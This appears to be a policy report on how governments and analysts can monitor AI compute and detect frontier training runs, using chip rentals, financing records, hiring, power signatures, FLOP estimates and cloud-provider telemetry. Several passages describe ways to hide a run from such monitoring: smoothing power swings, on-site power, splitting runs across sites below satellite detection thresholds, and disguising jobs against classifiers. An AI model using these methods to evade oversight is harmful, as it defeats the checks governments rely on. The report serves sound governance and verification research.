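The largest entry in ChinaTalk's table involves no smuggling. US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries, and ChinaTalk gives the most weight to a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A record of chip owners would correctly list those chips under Oracle, even with better sales data, although ByteDance uses them.

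Long-distance communication delays don't seem to prevent Chinese developers from using the rented chips for large training runs. The chips that need fast links to each other can all be in the same building in Johor, and the developer only has to send in the data and instructions and collect the finished model. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because of the delays, but a reader disputes this in the comments.

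There is little public evidence on how much computing Chinese customers rent. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. It concludes that the US government needs "Know Your Customer" rules, which would require cloud companies to identify the customers who rent their chips.

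## What do financing, contracts and hiring show?

Satellite images and chip sales usually identify the owner of a building or its chips, who may be renting them to someone else. Financial records are often better for identifying the customer. A company that borrows money for a data center has to convince lenders it can repay them, and its best evidence is usually a signed contract with whoever will use the computers.

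### Which records are public

Publicly traded US companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter and generally have four business days to disclose a major new contract. An S-1, which a company files before its first public share sale, contains much more detail.

| Record | What it can show | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly and annual accounts | Revenue from the largest customers, future purchases, leases that have not started | Customers' names, individual sites |
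| S-1 | Main suppliers, size of contracts, rights to cancel | Terms that the company blacks out as sensitive |
| Bond prospectus or loan announcement | Site, power, tenant, guarantor | The final user, if the tenant rents the site out again |
| Capital-spending guidance | A company's planned spending for the year | Which sites the money is for, and how much is for AI |
| Announced cloud contract | Developer, provider, a headline number of dollars or gigawatts | The guaranteed minimum |

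Capital-spending guidance is informative about a company like Google, which buys its own chips, but not about a developer that rents them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, enough for about 13 megawatts of data center at Epoch AI's usual cost estimate. By June 30, it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

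One party to a contract may disclose details that the other leaves out. When Anthropic (2026) announced its latest funding round in May, it mentioned access to chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 but gave no price. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX's share-sale documents, published around the same time, listed the price as $1.25 billion a month through 2029.

Analysts can sometimes match payments even when neither company names the other. Anthropic reported buying $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, but didn't say who supplied it. SpaceX reported revenue of $5.028 billion in the same quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the two amounts nearly match. This doesn't prove that both figures cover the same payments, since Anthropic may have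 bought short-term computing from several providers. It also doesn't show which buildings or chips Anthropic was using.

### Following the debt to five sites

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's August 2026 case study, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, traced nearly $50 billion of debt, in two parts, connected to the plan.

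The first part pays for chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company created solely for this deal, which buys more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Anyone who could see those payments could roughly estimate when the chips would be installed.

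The second part, about $15.2 billion, pays for buildings at five sites, all of which will supply Anthropic through Fluidstack, a cloud company. The last column below shows the debt divided by the IT power.

| Site | Project sponsor | IT power | Debt | Debt per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 billion |
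| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 billion |

Permits for Lake Mariner might lead an analyst to TeraWulf, whose project companies own the buildings. The project's debt also connects the site to Anthropic, a frontier developer. Fluidstack rents the buildings for an initial ten years, Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the capacity, and Google has promised lenders some protection if Fluidstack stops paying. Investors provided the debt before construction of the facilities began.

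The amount of debt is a poor guide to a site's size. Lake Mariner and River Bend have almost the same amount of debt, but Lake Mariner will have 54% more IT power. An analyst who divided each loan by $12 billion, Epoch's usual construction cost per gigawatt, would get about 270 megawatts for each site. Owners pay for part of a project with their own money, and that share varies.

### Anthropic's $895 billion

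On November 2, 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1 to add third-quarter results. It reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all" for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Eight days later, another amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

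The filings link Anthropic to its main providers. *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the company has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion, with some exceptions, even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which is based on the first version of the filing, reports that Anthropic has also agreed to deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

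The $5.0 billion spent on short-term contracts was about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and blamed it mainly on the short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals.

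Anthropic plans to replace its expensive short-term computing through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find land and power and run data centers dedicated to Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic secures data center space early but waits to commit to chips until it is more certain what it needs. A lease under this program could therefore reveal a site's power years ahead, possibly before Anthropic has decided which chips to put there.

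### How much computing would the money buy?

At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $895 billion would buy about 24 gigawatts, or 29 sites the size of Abilene. But this calculation treats rent as a purchase price. Anthropic's payments run to 2045, so they may pay for several generations of chips at the same site, and rent usually also covers electricity, interest and the provider's profit.

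It is easier to interpret the $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, because a year's payments can be compared with a year's costs. Suppose the chips and networking, which account for $26 billion of Epoch's figure, last five years, the length of Anthropic's TPU lease. Suppose the buildings, which account for the other $12 billion, last 15 years:

- $26 billion ÷ 5 + $12 billion ÷ 15 = $6 billion per gigawatt per year
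- $69.8 billion ÷ $6 billion ≈ 11.6 gigawatts

This is a high estimate because it leaves out electricity, interest and profit. If those doubled the price, the same payments would cover only 5.8 gigawatts.

The construction and chip costs are also uncertain. In late 2025 the research firm Bernstein put the total at about $35 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia put it at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). If a gigawatt costs $60 billion, split between chips and buildings as in Epoch's estimate, and the other expenses again double the price, the capacity estimate falls to 3.7 gigawatts. The range is then 3.7 to 11.6 gigawatts, a factor of about three, whereas Epoch's estimates of a single site's IT power are usually within a factor of 1.4.

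*AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary that draws on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. Both figures are within the range, but the range is too wide for this to be much of a test. Even an exact figure would not show how much of the capacity Anthropic planned to use for training, since it also needs capacity to serve its customers.

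### Why headline contracts overstate firm capacity

The largest number in a contract announcement is usually a total over many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that only half of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030, and less than 8% in the first 12 months.

About $213.8 billion of the total is for arrangements that a party can terminate, or that can't start until a provider secures financing, facilities or regulatory approval. For example, Cape Fear Advisors reports that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease for its facility. Nearly all the payments under these arrangements would come after September 2027, so the later capacity is the least certain.

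Subtracting the $213.8 billion doesn't leave only firm commitments, because that category seems to leave out at least most of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due in the first 12 months, less than two months of SpaceX payments at the full-delivery rate of about $3.1 billion a month. Either company can end the two SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If one gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would pay at most about $25 billion from October 2026 through May 2027, a fifth of the $120.5 billion headline figure.

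The words "up to" in a contract are another warning sign. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity, and in April Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. At Epoch's costs, building and equipping 5 gigawatts would take $150 billion to $190 billion, depending on whether the 5 gigawatts refers to total facility power or IT power. Even the current minimum commitment of $110 billion would not cover that. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper than average, but the gap suggests that Anthropic hasn't guaranteed payment for the full 5 gigawatts.

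Headline totals can also be too low. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in payments Anthropic expects under contracts without a fixed price. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that by November 5 Broadcom was backing a new $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic. That deal is far larger than the one Epoch had studied in August.

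Firm contracts don't guarantee that the computers will be used either. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay some providers even for idle capacity, while its own customers can leave at any time. If demand fell, Anthropic would keep paying for a while but might use much less of the capacity.

### Hiring

A data center needs staff before it opens. The operator may look for power engineers while planning the site and, in the last few months of construction, for technicians to install and repair servers. A job advertisement usually gives the town and the employer, and sometimes the type of equipment. This could reveal who will operate a site whose permits list only a shell company.

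Job advertisements for training staff are less useful. The engineers who run a large training job can work far from the data center, and a frontier developer needs them constantly. An opening for a pretraining engineer shows that a company trains models, which is usually already known, but not where or when the next run will start.

Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, can show whether a company filled the jobs it advertised. Several technicians moving to the same small town and listing the same employer is better evidence than an opening that the company may never fill. But people update their profiles late or not at all, and contractors employ many of the workers at a site.

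No published study appears to have measured how well hiring predicts a new data center or a new model. For data centers, researchers could compare Epoch's estimated opening dates with the dates of the first local job advertisements for technicians, and count the advertisements that never led to a site. Until someone does this, nobody knows the false-alarm rate, and an advertisement is only a reason to look for a permit or buy a satellite image.

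Some proposals for enforcing limits on AI would have governments monitor where leading researchers work. If a group of them left for an unknown employer or stopped publishing, that might point to a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. The same method would work less well for AI, because researchers often change jobs, companies already keep much of their work unpublished, and a developer could assign its existing staff to a secret run. Monitoring would also intrude on the privacy of many people who had done nothing wrong.

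### How early, and for whom?

Long-term financing can give at least as much warning as satellite images. Investors lent money for Anthropic's five sites before construction began, and the newly built sites in Epoch's profiles took 16 to 33 months to go from land clearing to operation. Some of Anthropic's contracts are for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, although those with the latest start dates are the least reliable.

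Quarterly accounts may come too late to reveal a training run before it ends. Anthropic published its third-quarter computing costs on November 2, four months after the quarter began. A developer could rent existing computers in July, finish a training run in August and report the cost in November. A government could see some documents earlier than the public. Anthropic filed its first draft confidentially with the SEC in June, according to PitchBook (2026), so the agency had a version almost five months before the public did.

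Private companies don't have to publish such accounts, but their landlords, lenders and suppliers may have to. The public learned what Anthropic was paying SpaceX from SpaceX's filing, about five months before Anthropic's own S-1 became public. This source of evidence is unavailable if a developer pays from its own cash and deals only with other private companies. A public company the size of Google could also include a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in its totals without listing it separately. Such a cluster would cost roughly $3 billion at Abilene's ratio of chips to power and Epoch's cost per gigawatt.

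Financial records reveal less about China. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly traded and publish accounts, but ByteDance and DeepSeek are private. Estimating capacity from spending also requires Chinese prices. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction, without the chips, at about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. A Chinese construction budget of $2.4 billion would therefore pay for about 400 megawatts, but an analyst who used American prices would estimate only 240.

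## Can outsiders tell who is using a site and what it is training?

Outsiders can often name the developer behind a large AI site, especially when someone has borrowed money to build it. They can rarely tell what job the developer's chips are running, how large it is or when it starts and ends, which are the facts a government most needs for early warning.

### Who is using the site?

Epoch AI's profile of Google's Omaha site lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". The guess is reasonable because Google owns the chips. But the site could be used for Google's cloud customers or its recommendation systems, and the cooling towers would look the same. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center can leave it unsure who uses the site and how much of it they use. Rental arrangements for particular sites are often secret.

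Rival developers can share a site. Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2, for example, while xAI trains its own models there. An image of the site can't show which part each company uses.

Analysts do better with a developer's total computing than with individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the power capacity OpenAI disclosed. Press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year led to a broadly similar figure. For Anthropic, Epoch had to combine weaker clues:

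- An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 70% of OpenAI's.
- Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's.
- Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's computing, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Using OpenAI's total as a base, we can estimate Anthropic's capacity at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from the memo, or about 700,000 from the cloud bill. Both estimates could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year. Epoch settled on "1 million or more", so at least half of Anthropic's computing was probably outside the Indiana campus.

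It isn't always clear who counts as the user, either. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI gets some of the revenue but doesn't control the chips. Counting this computing as OpenAI's would raise its total by around 25%, perhaps as much as 50%. Google's computing is also hard to divide, because the half of its AI computing that goes to its cloud business includes serving its own Gemini models to companies. Outside estimates from mid-2025 split Meta's computing about equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems. The systems that choose posts for Instagram are large transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, so even an inspector who saw the chips might not be able to tell which kind of work they were doing.

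### How much of a developer's computing goes to training?

The five developers with the most computing power together probably use less than half of the world's total. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the working total at the end of 2025. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the working total, which was about 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take three months to install and 12 million if they take six.

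Developers use much of their computing for work other than training new models. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion to serve users. Most of the remaining $5 billion paid for research and experiments, not the final training runs of released models. An experiment can use thousands of chips for days, so it may look like the start of a larger run even to someone inside the building.

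Anthropic has published a more recent breakdown, but only of its research computing. In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, AI-led research and development used about 12% of that computing and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Neither figure shows how much computing went into the company's next large model.

### Does training look different from outside?

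Pretraining makes a whole cluster's power use rise and fall, often every few seconds. All the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, and they draw much less power during the exchange. Inference doesn't normally have this effect, because users' requests arrive at different times and the variations largely cancel out.

Meta described these swings in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on a model it trained on up to 16,000 H100s. When the chips paused together to save progress or wait for data, or when the whole job started or stopped, the data center's power use could change almost instantly by tens of megawatts. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia studied data from real training jobs in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). They found that the swings grow with the size of the job, and warned that swings at certain frequencies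 could damage power-grid equipment.

The company running the computers can measure these power swings directly. The local utility could also measure them at the substation, but it would need fast instruments. An ordinary billing meter typically records energy use every 15 minutes, which averages out changes that last only seconds. Satellites and drones can't measure the swings either, because cooling water takes minutes to warm up, and the fans and the heat leaving the building don't follow such rapid changes.

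Even a utility with the right instruments could miss a training run, for several reasons:

- **Smoothing.** Operators have good reason to remove the swings, since they can damage equipment. They can use batteries, as xAI does in Memphis, or have chips do useless calculations during pauses. Nvidia built energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 servers for the same purpose.
- **On-site power.** If a site runs on its own turbines, the utility may see little or none of the variation.
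- **Other work.** A job that uses 5% of a campus causes a small swing in the total, which other jobs can obscure.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model spends much of this stage generating attempts at different speeds, so its power use can look more like inference.

Daily patterns in power use are not much better evidence. A site that serves users might be busiest during the day, while pretraining runs around the clock, but a developer can fill the quiet hours with experiments, and a popular model has users in every time zone. Power swings are therefore mainly useful for checking claims. If a developer told a government that it had paused a large pretraining run, a utility that had recorded a clear pattern could confirm that the pattern had stopped.

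### When a run uses several sites

A developer can train a model at more than one site. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its most capable model of 2023, across several data centers, according to the model's technical report. The chips that needed to exchange the most data were in the same cluster, and the clusters shared their updates to the model over Google's own network. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so that they can work on the same job.

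Some training methods need much less communication. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The groups communicated 500 times less than in the usual way of training, and the resulting model was as good. They tested only small models, so the result doesn't show that a frontier run would work equally well.

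Splitting a training run across sites makes each part harder to notice. To perform 10^26 FLOP in a month, a developer needs about 65,000 H100-equivalents if the chips average 30% of their peak speed. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, they would use about 54 megawatts. If the developer split the run among five sites, each would need about 11 megawatts for it, close to the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect a whole facility. If those were large existing sites, the developer would not need to build anything.

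An analyst would also need evidence that the five sites were training the same model. If the sites exchanged results at every training step, their power use would rise and fall at the same times, and someone with fast power measurements from all five could check for this pattern. With a method like DiLoCo, the sites would exchange results too rarely for this check to work well.

### Estimating compute from parameters and data

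Since outsiders can't watch a run, they usually estimate its size after the model comes out. The standard formula for pretraining is:

- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for making a prediction, and about four are for working out how to correct the parameters.

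Meta published both numbers for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

- 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Leading American developers seldom publish either number for their best models, so analysts infer them. They can start with the price of using the model, because a model with more parameters costs more to run. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count in the formula.

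Analysts can then estimate the number of tokens from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers add parameters, data and computing. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that the central use of these laws is to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data. If an analyst assumes that the developer chose the most efficient division, the size of the model implies the amount of data:

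- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × tokens per parameter × parameters²

Because the formula squares the number of parameters, an analyst who overestimates that number by 40% will nearly double the estimate of training compute. Developers also have reason to depart from the most efficient balance between model size and training data. A smaller model trained on extra data costs less to run, which matters to a company with many users.

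### Estimating compute from chips and time

Analysts can instead start with the hardware:

- Training FLOP = chips × peak speed × seconds × utilization

Utilization is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Llama 3.1 allows a check on this method too. Meta reported about 31 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. Training used 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed. To perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, the chips must have averaged about 35% of their peak 16-bit speed. Meta reported 38% to 43% during pretraining, so the two methods agree fairly well when a developer publishes the details.

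The table shows run times calculated with the formula, assuming 30% utilization and 8-bit speed. Epoch AI names Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center and says Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 would have about 1.2 million.

| H100-equivalents | Comparable site | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A small cluster | 195 days | 5.3 years |
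| 100,000 | Most of one Abilene building | 20 days | 195 days |
| 300,000 | Colossus 1 | 6.5 days | 65 days |
| 1.2 million | Colossus 2 | 1.6 days | 16 days |

With 16-bit arithmetic, every run would take about twice as long. The times for the largest sites are also optimistic, because keeping a million chips working together efficiently is difficult and a developer would rarely give one job a whole site.

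Still, a run of 10^26 FLOP at Colossus 2 could start and finish between two free satellite images, which are usually about three days apart. The small cluster would need more than six months, giving investigators much longer to find it, but it would use only 8 to 15 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. If that continues, the largest site in mid-2027 could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than a day.

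A developer's total capacity sets only a very loose limit on the size of its runs. With a million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, a company could complete about 190 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, or 19 of 10^27, if it used the chips for nothing else.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would also be too small to stand out in Anthropic's quarterly accounts. At 30% utilization, it would take about 47 million H100-equivalent hours. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Even if the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1 alone, an H100-equivalent hour would cost $5.70 and the run about $270 million. That is less than 3% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

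### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

When analysts know nothing about a model's size or hardware, they can estimate its training compute by comparing its test results with those of models whose training compute is known. A single test works poorly for this because the best models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale, so analysts can compare models that were never run on the same test. The method doesn't assume a particular relationship between capability and training compute, so anyone estimating compute from a score has to add that assumption.

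Ho and colleagues estimated that developers need only about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. A score that took 10^27 FLOP one year might therefore take about 1.7 × 10^26 the next. An analyst who inferred compute from a score but misjudged the developer's progress by six months would be off by a factor of about 2.4.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to infer from a model's scores how much pretraining it had. Anthropic has compared models' scores on its own capability index with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. An analyst who guessed the amount of pretraining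 from the scores would probably have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, which appears to be wrong.

Scaling laws connect loss to computing, but outsiders can't compare Anthropic's loss figures directly with OpenAI's because each company measures loss on its own data. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. The evaluation organization METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

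### Anthropic's statement of December 4, 2026

Outsiders seldom learn whether their estimates for closed models were right. An exception came on December 4, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in an essay that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP and wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Many of the models used considerably less than 10^26. The total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification from McCandlish that backslashN cites.

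Several earlier estimates had been higher:

- *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. Greenblatt based this on Anthropic's overall supply of computing.
- Former White House AI adviser David Sacks criticized a proposed 10^25 threshold on November 30, four days before Kaplan's statement. The threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.
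- Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates on LessWrong, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models.

If 10^27 was a guess about a typical leading Claude model, it was at least ten times too high. But "most" may leave out Anthropic's largest models, so Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos may still be right. Sacks, for his part, was not talking only about Anthropic. The statement is therefore better evidence against a general assumption about frontier models than against any one of these estimates.

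The assumption came partly from extending a trend. Epoch found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, but it has little data on closed models since early 2025. Epoch estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At fourfold annual growth, a frontier model would have used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by March 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also says the trend predicts roughly 10^27, but acknowledges finding no reliable estimates for recent models.

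Kaplan attributes the lower figures to better algorithms, which have contributed more than additional computing to recent gains. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, also reports his forecast that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. That would undermine laws that use 10^26 as a threshold. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating training data. A developer's data centers could therefore keep growing while its individual runs stayed fairly small, which would make site size an even worse guide to run size.

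Anthropic had corrected an earlier outside claim about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to a writer's note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said after an article came out that the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million would buy 15 million hours, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilization and 8-bit speed. So a rough cost figure, which only Anthropic had, would have been enough to correct the error.

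Outsiders can't check Anthropic's new statement either. It supports the company's argument that compute is a poor measure of capability, so Anthropic has an interest in people believing it. The statement fits the available evidence on Anthropic's capacity and spending, but that evidence reveals little about a single run, since it would also fit a claim that Anthropic's typical model had used 10^27 FLOP.

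### How Nesov revised an estimate

Nesov's response shows how much guesswork goes into estimates for a closed model. Nesov concluded that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably among the models below 10^26 FLOP, and changed several assumptions at once to fit that conclusion. The FLOP figure in the last column comes from putting Nesov's new assumptions into the formula for parameters and data.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
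|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | about 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

The hardware estimate fell by half, but the compute estimate fell by about three quarters. The revised version assumes slower 16-bit arithmetic, so a quarter of the operations would still take half as many chips the same length of time. Both versions imply a run of just under three months at 40% utilization.

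Nesov had estimated the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices. A smaller model should be cheaper to run, so the revised size would fit those prices only if the chips served users less efficiently than Nesov had assumed. Nesov therefore lowered the assumed efficiency from 60% or 70% to about 40%.

Anthropic's statement ruled out the old estimate but did not determine the right replacement, because other combinations of model size and training data would fit it just as well. For example, training a model with the original 650 billion active parameters on only 30 tokens per active parameter would take about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also below 10^26. That model, however, would have learned from much less data than Nesov considers likely.

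The change also lowered Nesov's forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 FLOP at 8-bit to about 1.5 × 10^27 at 16-bit. On the largest site in the table, a training run of the old size would take about 97 days at 8-bit speed, and one of the new size about 49 days at 16-bit speed. Such forecasts matter to a government that wants to know how much capacity to watch.

### Models that outsiders did not know about

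Kaplan's essay also disclosed three unreleased Anthropic models, one each from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI had disclosed an unreleased model two weeks earlier. Analysts were tracking both companies' data centers throughout this period, but the public learned about these models from the companies' charts.

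A pause in training is as hard for outsiders to detect as a training run. In late November, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The company still has customers to serve and experiments to run, so its data centers could stay just as busy during the delay. Outsiders could not tell from cooling fans, thermal images or monthly electricity use whether it had actually delayed pretraining.

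Even the dates of a training run can be unclear. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining a model after releasing an early version of it, and suggests that Opus 5.0 may have been an earlier version of Opus 5.5. Whether a new round of training counts as a new run depends on how runs are defined. A developer could also use a large model's output to train a smaller one, and the smaller model's total could be counted with or without the computing that went into the large one. An outsider who knew every chip in the building would still need the developer's records and an agreed way of counting to settle these questions.

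## What does a compute provider know, and what must it report?

A company that rents out AI chips has to know who is paying, how many chips each customer has and whether the machines are working. So its ordinary business records contain much of what outsiders estimate from cooling fans, permits and prices. But governments have seldom required providers to hand over these records, and most of the AI reporting laws now in force apply to developers instead.

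### What a provider has on file

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the records into five groups:

| Record | Examples | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Names, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, much of it |
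| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Hardly at all |
| Whole cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Partly, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| Single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The job itself | Code, data, training settings | The provider normally can't inspect these |

Providers already collect the first three kinds of record, and some also collect the fourth. The billing records are hard to fake because the provider itself assigns the chips. The provider also knows whether those chips have the fast links that pretraining needs.

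Names are less reliable, since a customer may be a front for someone else. But few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run, so a provider could realistically investigate each of them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers do what banks sometimes do and commission intelligence reports on whoever ultimately controls a risky customer.

### Recognizing a training run

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could detect a large training job without reading the customer's code. The simplest method uses only billing records. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on one fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run, and the length of the rental shows whether a run of a given size was possible.

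To learn whether the run actually happened, the provider would look at technical data. When the paper came out in 2024, the authors expected a frontier training run to have several features:

- It uses tens of thousands of chips at once.
- The chips stay about equally busy for the whole run.
- The machines exchange data in regular patterns, which depend on how the developer has divided the work.
- Little data goes to or from the internet, whereas a model serving users constantly receives requests and sends answers.

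In the proposed process, a provider would first collect examples of known jobs on each type of cluster it offers, and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into categories. It would then ask large customers what they intended to run, compare their answers with the classifier's results and investigate doubtful cases.

The early evidence for this was encouraging but indirect. A classifier trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing center reached 95% accuracy at telling ten AI model designs apart. This shows that jobs leave recognizable traces, but identifying frontier training is a different task. Heim and colleagues also note that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, so real customers' jobs would vary more.

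Even a classifier with a 5% error rate could flag too many jobs. Suppose a provider uses it to check 1,000 large jobs in a year, and only 10 are frontier training runs. The classifier would wrongly flag about 50 of the others, five times the number of real runs. Follow-up questions could clear most of them, but would take up the provider's and the customer's time.

### Tests since 2024

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested the question more directly, using readings that a chip already reports, such as its power, memory use and how busy it is. The data covered more than 100 hours of readings from 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning. The researchers had tried to disguise 59 of the training jobs as something else.

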